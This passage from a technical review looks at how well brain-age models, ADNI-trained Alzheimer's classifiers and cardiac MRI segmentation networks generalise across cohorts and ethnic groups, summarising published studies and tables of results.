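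Including the target cohort in training can help even more. When Dartora and colleagues added J-ADNI's 413 scans to the training data, the error for Japanese participants fell from 5.30 to 2.25 years, and accuracy elsewhere hardly changed. J-ADNI was then no longer an external test. The added scans introduced both Japanese brains and J-ADNI's scanners, so the improvement could come from either. The 2.25-year error may also be slightly too low, because Dartora and colleagues describe keeping each person's scans in the same data split only for a different version of their model.

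### Older-looking brains in Latin America

When a model predicts age from brain scans, a large error in a new population is hard to interpret. If the model overestimates the ages of people in one country by five years, it may work poorly on their scans, or their brains may be in worse condition than those of people the same age elsewhere.

Moguilner, Baez and colleagues (2024) favour the second explanation for Latin America in *Brain clocks capture diversity and disparities in aging and dementia*. They studied 5,306 people from 15 countries, including seven in Latin America and the Caribbean. They trained one model on functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and another on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. They did not use T1-weighted scans.

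When they trained the models on healthy people from other regions and applied them to healthy Latin Americans, the average brain age gap was 5.60 years with fMRI and 5.24 with EEG. When they trained on Latin Americans and tested on the others, the gaps were −2.52 and −2.34 years. (The formula printed in the paper would give these numbers the opposite meaning, but the text treats positive values as overestimates. The gap also rises from healthy people to patients with Alzheimer's, as one would expect on that reading.)

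Several findings support the idea that the difference lies in the people. If the models had simply become erratic in a new region, the gap would not have reversed so neatly. fMRI and EEG use different equipment, so a technical explanation would need two separate faults that happened to bias the results in the same direction. Image quality did not differ between the groups, and adjusting for age and education did not remove the differences. The healthy Latin Americans in the fMRI data were 12 years older on average than the others. Age predictions are usually pulled towards the average age of the training data, which should have made this group look younger, not older.

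Women in Latin America had larger gaps than men there (6.9 years against 3.7 with fMRI). This difference is harder to attribute to equipment, unless the region's men and women tended to be scanned on different machines.

A constant difference between scanners would also produce this reversal. If Latin American scanners made brains look older to a model trained elsewhere, other scanners would make brains look younger to a model trained in Latin America. Moguilner and colleagues rescaled the brain-age gaps so that each type of scanner had the same minimum and maximum, and the results stayed much the same. But the averages could still differ between scanner types, so a scanner effect could remain after the rescaling.

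A more serious problem is that models trained and tested within Latin America overestimated the ages of healthy people by 3.18 years with fMRI and 5.34 years with EEG. The EEG error was as large as when the model was trained on data from another region. A model should be about right on average for new people from the population it was trained on, however quickly that population ages, because its training data defined what is normal at each age. At least part of the apparent ageing therefore looks like poor model fit.

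Recruitment may also have contributed. Many of the fMRI participants from outside Latin America came from ADNI, whose healthy volunteers are medically screened and unusually well educated. The Latin American participants came from a separate dementia research consortium. If its healthy volunteers were more typical of the general public, their brains could look older than those of ADNI's volunteers even if the two populations aged at the same rate.

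Moguilner and colleagues link the larger gaps to income inequality, air pollution and the burden of disease. These measures describe whole countries, and the fMRI data come from only eight. Everyone in Peru has the same inequality score, so the effect of inequality is hard to separate from the effects of Peru's scanners, clinics and recruitment methods. Data on individual participants' income or ethnicity might have helped, but the study had none.

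### How to tell ageing from error

Even a gap that reflects real anatomy need not mean that a brain is ageing quickly. *Individual variations in 'brain age' relate to early-life factors* tested a model trained on 38,682 UK Biobank participants on people who had two scans each. The gap was more closely related to early life than to how much the brain changed between scans. Someone may have had an older-looking brain since youth and be ageing at a normal rate.

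The size of the gap also depends on the model. *Analysis of Brain Age Gap across Subject Cohorts and Prediction Model Architectures* (Dular and Špiclin, 2024) compared five networks, and all of them predicted older brain ages for people with diabetes. The average gap was 0.79 years with one network and 2.13 years with another.

Researchers often fit a straight line to correct age predictions that fall too close to the average age in the training data, but this can leave errors behind. In *MRI-based and metabolomics-based age scores act synergetically for mortality prediction* (2024), the preprint of the Dutch study, the correction reduced the joint model's error by about a year in Rotterdam and Leiden but by less than 0.1 years in Maastricht. A researcher who assumed it had worked everywhere could mistake the remaining error for a difference in brain health.

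Two kinds of repeat scan would help to separate the explanations.

| Cause of a large average gap | Same people scanned in both countries within weeks | Same people scanned on one machine years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Faster ageing | Estimated ages agree | Gap grows |
| Lasting difference in anatomy | Estimated ages agree | Gap stays about the same |
| Scanner or processing | Estimated ages differ | Gap stays about the same |
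| Movement or poor image quality | Estimated ages vary with quality | Gap varies with quality |

A study that repeats scans over several years needs many participants, because the expected change is small. Suppose people in one country have an average gap of five years between estimated and actual age at 65, because their brains have aged 10% faster since they were 15. Over the next five years, the gap would grow by only half a year. Dartora and colleagues saw some people's estimated ages jump by several years between scans taken a year apart, which they attribute to noisy images. If such noise meant that the change in each person's gap had a standard deviation of two years, a study would need about 400 people in each country to measure the average change there to within roughly 0.2 years. Both groups should be the same age, since models pull estimates towards the average age in their training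 data, which can make gaps shrink as people get older.

Change in the gap may be more useful than a single measurement. Cheng and colleagues found that, among 81 healthy older Singaporeans, those whose gap grew faster went on to decline more in executive function, the skills used for planning and switching between tasks. The gap at the first scan did not significantly predict this decline after correction for multiple tests.

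A clinic that only wants to compare patients with healthy people nearby can avoid much of the difficulty by using a model trained on healthy local people. *Accelerated brain ageing in migraine* (2026) uses a model trained on 1,318 healthy people at five Taiwanese centres, so differences between Taiwan and Britain matter much less, whatever their cause. But such a model can't show whether brains in Taiwan age faster than brains elsewhere, because its baseline is the Taiwanese average.

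Adapting a foreign model to local scans has the same limitation, and it could also weaken the signs of disease that doctors want to detect. *International Transfer of Stochastic Cortical Self-Reconstruction* (2026) can check for this by including patients in its tests. It takes a model of cortical thickness trained on 25,338 UK Biobank participants and adapts it with 640 scans of healthy Chinese people. It then tests the model on healthy Chinese people across almost the whole lifespan, and on 60 patients with Alzheimer's and 60 with MCI alongside healthy people of similar age. If adaptation removes only the difference between the cohorts, the patients should still differ from the healthy people.

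## How well do Alzheimer's classifiers trained on ADNI work on other patients?

Classifiers trained on ADNI usually do almost as well in AIBL, the Australian study most like ADNI, but lose more accuracy in other studies and in ordinary clinics. They also keep more of their accuracy on new patients when telling people with dementia from healthy people than when predicting who will develop dementia. The loss seems to depend less on the country than on how ill the patients are, how doctors diagnosed them and whom researchers compare them with.

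### Data leakage and the first careful tests

By 2019, more than 30 papers had described convolutional networks that classified Alzheimer's from structural MRI, some with accuracies of 95% or more. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed 32 of them and found clear data leakage in six, meaning that test data had influenced the training. Ten others described their methods too poorly to rule it out.

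The simplest leak occurs when researchers cut each scan into flat slices and split the data by slice instead of by person. Another occurs when they use test scores to choose a network's design.

Wen and colleagues deliberately put brain scan slices from the same people in both the training and evaluation data. Their network's balanced accuracy was 1.00 on this leaked data, but only 0.75 on new people from ADNI and 0.80 on AIBL. They also cite two teams that reran the public code behind a reported accuracy of 99% and each got 82%.

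For the fair test, they trained several networks on ADNI, along with a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler method that classifies each scan using a weighted sum of its voxels. They set aside 100 patients and 100 healthy participants from ADNI for testing, and did not use any of the test sets until peer review had ended. Balanced accuracy for diagnosis ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 in ADNI and from 0.73 to 0.88 among 505 people in AIBL. It was lower among 154 people in the American OASIS dataset, at 0.61 to 0.73.

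OASIS is from the same country as ADNI but uses a looser definition of Alzheimer's. It counts anyone who scores above zero on the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) as a patient, where 0.5 means very mild impairment and 1 means mild dementia. Some OASIS patients would therefore be in the MCI group in ADNI. Of the 78 OASIS patients, 56 had a CDR of 0.5, compared with 160 of 336 in ADNI. Part of the drop in performance comes from this difference in labels, and Wen and colleagues had not expected their models to do well on OASIS.

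Accuracy also depends on which healthy people are in the test set. *A reproducible 3D convolutional neural network with dual attention module (3D-DAM)* (2023) reports that a network trained on ADNI was 83.4% accurate on OASIS, with similar accuracy for patients and healthy people. Its healthy group had an average age of 65, compared with 76 for Wen and colleagues, who used only people aged 62 or over. Younger brains have shrunk less, so they are easier to tell from the brains of Alzheimer's patients. The networks also differed, so age may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

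Predicting which people with MCI would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years was harder. Balanced accuracy was 0.69 to 0.76 in ADNI and 0.44 to 0.68 in AIBL, where some models did no better than guessing. But AIBL had only 33 suitable people, 13 of whom stayed stable, so classifying one more of those 13 correctly would have raised balanced accuracy by almost 0.04. The AIBL group was also about four years older than the ADNI group.

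### Patients at Dutch memory clinics

Bron, Klein and colleagues (2020) trained an SVM and a convolutional network on 336 patients and 520 people without dementia from ADNI, then tested them on patients from the memory clinics of eight Dutch university hospitals (*Cross-Cohort Generalizability of Deep and Conventional Machine Learning for MRI-based Diagnosis*). The Dutch test group had 199 Alzheimer's patients and 138 people with subjective cognitive decline, who report memory problems but do not have MCI or dementia.

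The SVM's AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.896, and the network's fell from 0.933 to 0.876. Both models used maps of grey matter calculated from the scans. The models did worse in both countries when they used scans that had only been roughly aligned and evened out in brightness.

Bron and colleagues call the drop minor, but the Dutch groups may have been easier to tell apart because of their ages. The Dutch patients were 73 on average and the comparison group 63, while both ADNI groups averaged about 74. A model that responds to ordinary age-related brain shrinkage would separate groups ten years apart somewhat more easily.

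They also applied the models to people with MCI, assuming that those whose brains already look like those of Alzheimer's patients are more likely to get worse. The AUC fell from 0.756 in ADNI to 0.665 in the Dutch group for the SVM, and from 0.742 to 0.702 for the network. The Dutch group had only 139 participants, so the SVM's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.76, and the true loss could be large or close to zero. Some of the Dutch participants also had less than three years of follow-up, so a few whom the study counts as stable may have developed dementia later.

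### Tests since 2025

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed East Asian test in *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction*. They pretrained a network on scans from more than 200 sites and fine-tuned it on 6,856 ADNI scans. They then applied it unchanged to SILCODE, a study of older Han Chinese people at a Beijing hospital with a single 3T GE scanner. The AUC for telling Alzheimer's from normal cognition was 0.913, compared with more than 0.96 in ADNI and three other Western datasets.

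Lu and colleagues think age is the most likely reason for the loss, since SILCODE participants were about 67 on average and those in the training data about 76. In a small subset with ages matched to the training data, the AUC was 0.962. That is encouraging for use across ethnic groups, but SILCODE's patients were also more severely ill, and advanced disease is easier to see on a scan. They needed a CDR of at least 1 for the diagnosis, and averaged 17 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and thinking, compared with 23 for the ADNI patients in Wen and colleagues' study. Some of that difference may be due to schooling, since SILCODE's patients had less of it and that also lowers MMSE scores.

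The model was less precise at predicting future dementia. Among 124 SILCODE participants with MCI, it put 49 of the 57 who later developed Alzheimer's dementia in its high-risk group, but also 33 of the 67 who did not. The abstract's figure of 90.5% for detection two to three years before diagnosis comes only from scans of people who later developed the disease, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

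In *Volumetric imaging analysis using deep learning classifier for various stages of dementia*, Cheung, Mak and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort people into Alzheimer's, MCI and healthy groups from the volumes of 39 brain regions. The best model correctly classified 74.3% of images from ADNI centres that had supplied no training data, but 59.7% of images from a Hong Kong memory clinic. Both test sets had 28 Alzheimer's, 91 MCI and 57 healthy images, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the drop. Labelling every image as MCI would have been right 52% of the time. The model was 98% accurate on its training images, so it was already overfitted to them before it was tested outside ADNI.

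Other East Asian tests are about predicting decline. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026), a review, lists a study that used ADNI to predict progression from MCI in Japan's J-ADNI. *Predicting cognitive decline* describes a network trained on 845 ADNI 1 scans, then applied to 109 cognitively normal Chinese people, 40 of whom had MCI seven years later. Those 40 were four years older than the others at the start and had almost three years less schooling, so a model could partly predict their decline just by detecting older brains.

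In Latin America, the evidence comes from positron emission tomography (PET) scans that show how the brain uses sugar. *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* (2025) tested ADNI-trained models on scans from the FLENI Institute in Buenos Aires. AUCs fell from up to 0.96 and 0.97 in ADNI to as low as 0.82 and 0.80. The drop might be larger or smaller for MRI models.

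Results on two London datasets show how much the choice of patients affects accuracy. The first, MIRIAD, has 46 people with Alzheimer's and 23 healthy people, all scanned on one 1.5T scanner. *LoV3D* (2026), a model developed on ADNI, classified 95.4% of MIRIAD's 523 scans correctly without retraining. It recognised every dementia scan, and its 24 errors were all healthy scans it labelled as mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

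*Neuroimaging‐based artificial intelligence for predicting dementia progression* (Martin, Biondo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on scans from 1,140 patients of a London mental health trust, of whom about 20% were Black and 11% Asian. Each patient either received a dementia diagnosis at least three months after the scan or had no record of dementia. Models trained on ADNI, on a larger American collection called NACC, or on both were right 65.3% to 68.6% of the time. The task was harder than MIRIAD's because the patients had not yet been diagnosed when scanned, and those without dementia had still come to a clinic with some problem. The abstract gives no separate results for ethnic groups.

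No published study seems to have taken an MRI classifier trained only on ADNI and tested it on patients in South Asia or Africa, although some work on foundation models has used dementia scans from Nigeria.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* found that networks trained on the same ADNI participants varied widely in how well they worked on people in Austria. The reference model's performance fell by about 9%. One other version did as well as in ADNI, one fell by 13%, and two did little better than guessing. The software that removes the skull produced systematically different brain volumes in the Austrian scans, which may have contributed to the reference model's drop. The patients came from a dementia registry and the healthy people from a separate stroke-prevention study, so differences between the two studies could also have affected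 the scores.

Results from American tests also vary widely. *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data* retrained three published networks on ADNI and tested them on OASIS. Accuracy fell from 98% to 67% for one network and from 74% to 50% for another, but rose from 74% to 78% for the third. The third network's original paper had reported 98.7% on ADNI, so the retrained version was already far less accurate than claimed before it was tested on outside data.

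Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026), in *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*, predicted how fast people's CDR scores would worsen. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation between people that a model accounts for. A model that predicts the test group's average for everyone scores zero, and a worse model scores below zero. A model trained on ADNI's brain measurements alone had an R² of 0.21 in ADNI and −0.02 in OASIS-3. Adding cognitive tests, genetic data and other health information raised these to 0.41 and 0.31.

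### The results side by side

The last five rows of the table are about prognosis, and the others are about diagnosis. The figures from Wen and colleagues are for a network that used only the region around the hippocampus and was trained on each person's first scan. The figures from Bron and colleagues are for the SVM.

| Test cohort and country | Training data | Scanner | People | Internal score | External score | Source |
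|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBL, Australia | ADNI | Protocol like ADNI's | 505 | Balanced accuracy 0.89 | 0.84 | Wen and colleagues |
| OASIS, US | ADNI | Protocol unlike ADNI's | 154 | Balanced accuracy 0.89 | 0.69 | Wen and colleagues |
| OASIS, US | ADNI | – | – | Accuracy 98%, 74%, 74% | 67%, 50%, 78% | *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data* |
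| Memory clinics, Netherlands | ADNI | GE, Philips and Siemens; 1.5T and 3T | 337 | AUC 0.94 | 0.90 | Bron and colleagues |
| SILCODE, China | More than 200 sites, then ADNI | One GE 3T | 473 scans | AUC above 0.96 | 0.91 | Lu and colleagues |
| Memory clinic, Hong Kong | ADNI | – | 176 images | AUC 0.76 | 0.68 | Cheung and colleagues |
| FLENI, Argentina | ADNI | PET | – | AUC 0.96, 0.97 | 0.82, 0.80 | *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* |
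| Two cohorts, Austria | ADNI | – | – | – | About 9% below internal score | *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* |
| MIRIAD, UK | ADNI | One 1.5T | 69 | – | 95% of scans correct | *LoV3D* |
| Clinic patients, London | ADNI, NACC or both | – | 1,140 | – | Accuracy 65–69% | Martin and colleagues |
| AIBL, Australia | ADNI | Protocol like ADNI's | 33 with MCI | Balanced accuracy 0.74 | 0.60 | Wen and colleagues |
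| Memory clinics, Netherlands | ADNI | GE, Philips and Siemens; 1.5T and 3T | 139 with MCI | AUC 0.76 | 0.67 | Bron and colleagues |
| SILCODE, China | More than 200 sites, then ADNI | One GE 3T | 124 with MCI | – | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 51% | Lu and colleagues |
| OASIS-3, US | ADNI, MRI only | – | 662 | R² 0.21 | −0.02 | Hüppi and colleagues |
| OASIS-3, US | ADNI, all data | – | 662 | R² 0.41 | 0.31 | Hüppi and colleagues |

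The rows differ in task and measure, so a drop of 0.05 in one can't be compared directly with the same drop in another. Still, distance from North America is a poor predictor of how much performance drops. Results were better at a hospital in Beijing than on an American dataset with a looser definition of the disease.

### Why AIBL is an easy test and a memory clinic a hard one

AIBL resembles ADNI in most ways that matter to a classifier. *MRI-based Alzheimer's disease prediction via distilling the knowledge in multi-modal data* (2021) notes that the two have similar aims and scanning protocols. Wen and colleagues add that they have similar entry criteria, and that doctors in both make the diagnosis after a series of clinical tests. AIBL's patients were 74 years old on average, and ADNI's were 75. A good score on AIBL shows that a model has not just memorised ADNI's participants, but these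 similarities make it weak evidence of how well the model would work on other scanners or less carefully selected patients.

AIBL is also a poor dataset for testing predictions about MCI. The 2021 paper found only 37 suitable people in it, about as few as Wen and colleagues did. They had follow-up visits every 18 months, compared with every six months for most of ADNI's MCI group, so AIBL's dates for the start of dementia are less precise.

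Memory clinics see patients whom ADNI excluded, such as people with signs of vascular dementia or most other brain diseases. *A computational model to describe multi-regional brain architecture during neurodegeneration* argues for training on people with Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia, because some memory clinic patients have these instead of Alzheimer's. A model trained only on Alzheimer's patients and healthy volunteers may classify any shrunken brain as Alzheimer's. Damaged blood vessels, which often accompany Alzheimer's, can also make classification harder.

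Clinic patients can also be younger than ADNI participants, and their diagnoses are less strictly separated. ADNI used fixed cut-offs on cognitive tests, but the Dutch clinics did not, as Bron and colleagues note. ADNI's MCI group had mainly memory problems, while the Dutch group had a broader range of problems.

Some of a model's apparent errors will be cases where the doctor's diagnosis was wrong. Borchert and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20% of people with dementia may be misdiagnosed. If a fifth of the diagnoses used as labels in a test were wrong, a model that identified every patient's disease correctly would have a measured accuracy of only 80%.

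### Poor ranking or a badly placed cut-off?

The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so accuracy can fall in a new clinic even if the classifier still ranks patients well. Bron and colleagues' results suggest that both the ranking and the cut-off contributed to the drop in accuracy in the Netherlands. The confidence intervals for the Dutch and ADNI results overlapped for AUC but not for accuracy.

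In SILCODE, the best cut-off was 0.38 instead of the usual 0.5, at which the model detected 95.2% of Alzheimer's scans and correctly classified 85.6% of normal ones. Lu and colleagues chose this cut-off using the same scans, so these figures are probably a little higher than they would be for new patients. They also warn against reading the score as a probability of disease without recalibrating it.

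One common reason for a bad cut-off is prevalence shift, where the disease is more or less common in the new data than in the training data. In *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026), 43% of the ADNI training samples for telling Alzheimer's from normal cognition came from Alzheimer's patients, compared with 15% of samples in OASIS-3 and 14% in AIBL. In *AdaptAD*, 48% of training participants were impaired, compared with 26% in its OASIS-3 test, and the paper attributes the poor fit of its probabilities to this difference.

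Hüppi and colleagues' negative R² may partly reflect the same kind of problem. ADNI participants worsened by an average of 0.46 CDR points a year, and OASIS-3 participants by 0.25. If the model overestimated everyone's decline by that difference, R² would fall by about 0.12 even if the model ranked participants perfectly. R² actually fell by 0.23, so a simple correction for the difference might recover around half of the loss.

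Martin and colleagues' accuracy of 65% to 69% also depends on a cut-off, and they do not report an AUC. Their other analysis suggests that the scores were still informative. Among patients of the same age, sex and MMSE score, those the ADNI model scored at 0.8 would be diagnosed with dementia at about 2.5 times the rate of those it scored at 0.2.

Moving the cut-off cannot repair lower AUCs, such as those in Buenos Aires and Hong Kong. AUC can fall even if the model analyses scans equally well, because patients at an earlier stage have brains that look more like healthy ones. In OASIS-3, 126 of *AdaptAD*'s 189 Alzheimer's patients had a CDR of only 0.5, and their average MMSE score was 24.9, compared with 21.3 in ADNI. The model scored many of them like ADNI's MCI group. Its performance was similar across OASIS-3's scanner models, so the patients probably mattered more than the scanners in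 that test.

### Where accuracy held up

Most of the tests that showed little or no loss in performance compared people who clearly had dementia with people who clearly did not, as in AIBL, MIRIAD and the age-matched part of SILCODE. The people in AIBL and the SILCODE subset were also close in age to those in the training data.

Several of these models used grey-matter maps instead of nearly raw scans. Wen and colleagues' SVM, which used them, had a balanced accuracy of 0.88 in both ADNI and AIBL, and Lu and colleagues' network used similar maps. Such processing removes some differences between scanners, but it can't correct for a different definition of the disease, and the same SVM scored only 0.70 in OASIS. Using measurements of brain regions doesn't guarantee success either, since the models that did badly in Hong Kong and in the MRI-only test on OASIS-3 relied on them.

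## Do models work less well for the groups these cohorts under-represent?

Some models do. Those that outline the heart on UK Biobank scans are often less accurate for Black, Asian and mixed-race people than for White people, and the size of the gap depends on the mix of people in the training data. The evidence on brain scans is weaker. Researchers have found that models outline certain brain regions more accurately for some ethnic groups than for others, but ADNI has too few Black and Asian dementia patients to measure precisely any gap in diagnosis.

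Unlike tests on outside cohorts, comparisons within UK Biobank involve matching scanners and settings, so equipment can't easily explain a difference between ethnic groups.

An overall average can hide such a difference almost completely. If 95% of a test set has a Dice score of 0.93 and the other 5% has 0.85, the mean is 0.926. Closing the gap would raise the mean by only 0.004. A developer who cared only about the mean would gain more by raising the majority's score from 0.930 to 0.935.

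### Heart scans in UK Biobank

UK Biobank's heart scans are short videos of the beating heart. To measure how well the heart pumps, software outlines the left and right ventricles (the two main pumping chambers) and the muscle around the left one. It does this once when the heart is fullest and again when it has contracted most.

In *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2021) trained nnU-Net on scans from 4,723 participants and tested it on scans from 590 others. nnU-Net is a widely used outlining network that adjusts its own settings to each dataset. About 80% of the participants were White. Ten experts had drawn the reference outlines without knowing anyone's ethnicity or sex.

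The average Dice score was 0.935 for White participants, 0.889 for Asian, 0.859 for Black and 0.845 for mixed-race participants. The gap was much wider for some structures, such as the contracted right ventricle, where the score was 0.909 for White participants and 0.719 for Black participants. Men and women had almost identical scores, and the dataset had similar numbers of each, so the researchers suspected that under-representation caused the ethnic gap.

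They then tried three remedies, along with a smaller training set that had equal numbers from each group:

- **Balanced batches.** A network learns from a few scans at a time, and here each batch drew equally on all six groups.
- **Race classifier.** A second network learned to identify race while the first learned to outline the heart, and the two trained together.
- **Separate models.** The network trained on everyone, and the researchers then fine-tuned one copy for each group.
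- **Small balanced set.** The network trained on equal numbers from each group, with only 522 people in all.

The table gives the Dice scores. The White scores for these four approaches are worked back from the published averages over the six groups.

| Group | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | Race classifier | Separate models | Small balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.935 | 0.909 | 0.928 | 0.911 | 0.793 |
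| Asian | 0.889 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Black | 0.859 | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| Mixed | 0.845 | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.810 |
| Chinese | 0.838 or 0.876 (the paper gives both) | 0.944 | 0.882 | 0.930 | 0.808 |
| Other | 0.857 | 0.935 | 0.883 | 0.931 | 0.807 |

Balanced batches raised the score of every minority group by about 0.05 or more and lowered the White score by 0.026. Because most participants were White, the average over everyone would have fallen from about 0.920 to 0.915, so a developer who looked only at that average would have rejected balanced batches.

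Training on the small balanced set made the model's performance nearly equal across groups, but low. Even for Black participants, the model performed worse than it did under ordinary training, because it had so few scans to learn from.

### Changing the training mix

In a more controlled experiment, *A systematic study of race and sex bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2022) varied the ethnic mix of the training set while keeping its size fixed. It used only UK Biobank participants without heart disease or its main risk factors. Each training set had 176 people, half of them women, and each test set had 84, split equally between the two ethnic groups.

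| Minority share of training set | Black | White | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.974 | 0.913 |

The first pair of columns comes from the experiment with Black and White participants, and the second pair from the one with Asian and White participants. In both, replacing 44 White people with 44 from the minority group closed the gap without lowering the score for White participants. When the two groups were equal in number, the minority group had the higher score. The researchers suggest that White participants' hearts may vary more and so be harder to outline.

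A group's share of the training data may matter as much as the number of its members included. UK Biobank has expert heart outlines for only about 240 Black participants, so the 2021 training set probably included around 190 of them, or 4% of the set. That is over four times the 44 who were enough here, yet the 2021 model had a large gap. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected participants differently.

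A lower Dice score did not clearly lead to worse clinical measurements. Lee and colleagues also calculated heart volumes and the ejection fraction, the share of blood that a ventricle pumps out with each beat, and found no consistent pattern by ethnicity in the errors. An outline that is slightly too wide in one place and too narrow in another lowers the Dice score, but the volume can still be right.

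The size of the gap also depends on the network. In *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with four networks and matched the groups by age. All four had an ethnic gap with some training mixes. The largest difference in favour of White participants was 0.18 with Swin-Unet, 0.088 with U-Net and 0.044 with DeepLabv3+.

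Three of the four networks also outlined men's hearts more accurately than women's, even when the training set contained only women. One possible reason is that women's hearts are smaller on average. An error of the same thickness along the edge takes up a larger share of a small heart, so it lowers the Dice score more. The fourth network, nnU-Net, had no significant sex gap with any mix of men and women in the training set.

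### What the networks respond to

In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024) studied 218 Black and 218 White UK Biobank participants, matched by age and sex, to find the source of the ethnic gap. They trained a network to tell the two groups apart from a single heart image, then removed parts of the image.

| What the network received | Accuracy (50% is guessing) |
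|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Image with the heart blurred out | 91.3% |
| Expert outlines only | 74.2% |
| Image cropped to the heart | 55.4% |

Most of the information about race in the images was outside the heart. The network's attention maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts, such as faint repeated copies of the skin and fat layers. When the researchers trained the outlining network on cropped images, the gap between Black and White participants narrowed but remained significant.

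They also found that race can be identified from an outlining network's internal description of an image about 95% of the time, and they call this a likely cause of the accuracy gap. It can't explain the gap by itself, because the 95% figure was the same whether the training set was all White, all Black or evenly mixed, while the gap changed greatly with the mix.

Race may be a proxy for body fat. The Black participants had an average body mass index of 28.6, compared with 26.9 for the White participants. If the network is less accurate when the layer of fat is thicker or differently distributed, it should also do worse on some White people, and adding heavier people of any background to the training set would help more than adding lean Black people.

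Nobody has yet identified such a factor. In the 2022 experiment, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues checked a range of alternatives and found none that explained the gap (*Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 2022). In the 2024 study, body mass index did not significantly predict the Dice score within either group. But that analysis had 17 variables and a test set of only 84 people, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

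It did find that the year of the scan predicted the score for Black participants. By chance, the White participants had been scanned earlier. The researchers rematched the groups by year and repeated the experiment, and the gap stayed the same, so they ruled out scan year as the explanation.

### Fifteen Black participants in 4,236

The most detailed test of remedies deliberately starts from an extreme imbalance. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, trained nnU-Net on 4,221 White and 15 Black UK Biobank participants. They tested it on 469 other White and 223 other Black participants, and compared three ways of giving the 15 more influence:

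- **Oversampling** fills half of each training batch with Black participants, so the network sees the same 15 people again and again.
- **Reweighing** leaves the batches alone and multiplies each error by a weight that is larger for the smaller group.
- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) works on reducing the error of whichever group currently has the higher one.

They also tried cropping the images to the heart. In one version, they used the expert outline to position the crop, which is impossible in a clinic because nobody has drawn the outline yet. In the other, one network found the heart and a second outlined it. The table gives median Dice scores.

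| Training method | Whole image, White | Whole image, Black | Expert crop, White | Expert crop, Black | Two-network crop, White | Two-network crop, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.941 |
| Reweighing | 0.891 | 0.831 | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.951 | 0.935 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.955 | 0.943 |

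Oversampling cut the gap on whole images from 0.050 to 0.003, which was no longer significant. It added no new participants, which again suggests that a group's share of each batch matters. The network's accuracy on other Black participants rose, although one would expect it to memorise the 15 people it saw so often.

Reweighing made the gap slightly worse, even though it is meant to have much the same effect as oversampling. The formula weights errors on Black participants at about 0.996 and errors on White participants at about 0.004. Most batches would have contained no Black participants, so the network probably learned very little from those batches and then changed abruptly when one of the 15 Black participants appeared. The researchers instead suggest that reweighing shifted training away from the larger group.

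Cropping helped both groups, but combining remedies did not always help. On whole images, oversampling with Group DRO left a larger gap (0.009) than oversampling alone.

In a parallel experiment with Asian participants, oversampling on whole images closed a gap of 0.049. With the two-network crop, oversampling widened the gap from 0.022 to 0.063, because the score for Asian participants fell from 0.936 to 0.895. Lee and colleagues call the combination of oversampling and the two-network crop the best method overall, based on their results for Black and White participants.

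### Why the gap disappeared at a London hospital

The researchers then tested the models on 84 patients with suspected high blood pressure at St Thomas' Hospital in London, 54 of them Black and 30 White. The ordinary model, trained on almost no Black people, had a median Dice score of 0.886 for White patients and 0.879 for Black patients. The difference was not significant (p = 0.093), a result the researchers call surprising.

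The small number of patients only partly explains why the test did not detect a gap. Judging by the spread of the scores, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.015. The test could therefore have missed a gap of 0.02, but it would probably have detected one of 0.05, the size seen in UK Biobank.

The hospital test was also easier in one respect, because it left out images of the contracted heart and used only images of the heart at its fullest. The hospital does not routinely outline the heart muscle in the contracted images. In the 2021 study, the gap between White and Black participants averaged 0.098 in images of the contracted heart and 0.054 in images of the full heart.

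The White patients also differed more from the training data than UK Biobank's White test participants did. Their average age was 40 and their average body mass index was 29.6, compared with 65 and 26.7 in the training set. These differences may have reduced the advantage that White participants had in UK Biobank. The scanner was a 1.5T Siemens machine, like UK Biobank's heart scanners, which may help explain why the model worked well for both groups.

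At the hospital, oversampling on whole images slightly lowered the score for both groups, to 0.885 and 0.872. The two-network crop raised the scores to 0.917 and 0.903, and adding oversampling raised them further, to 0.928 and 0.920. Cropping is the better supported remedy, since it improved accuracy for Black and White people in both places.

### Outlining brain regions

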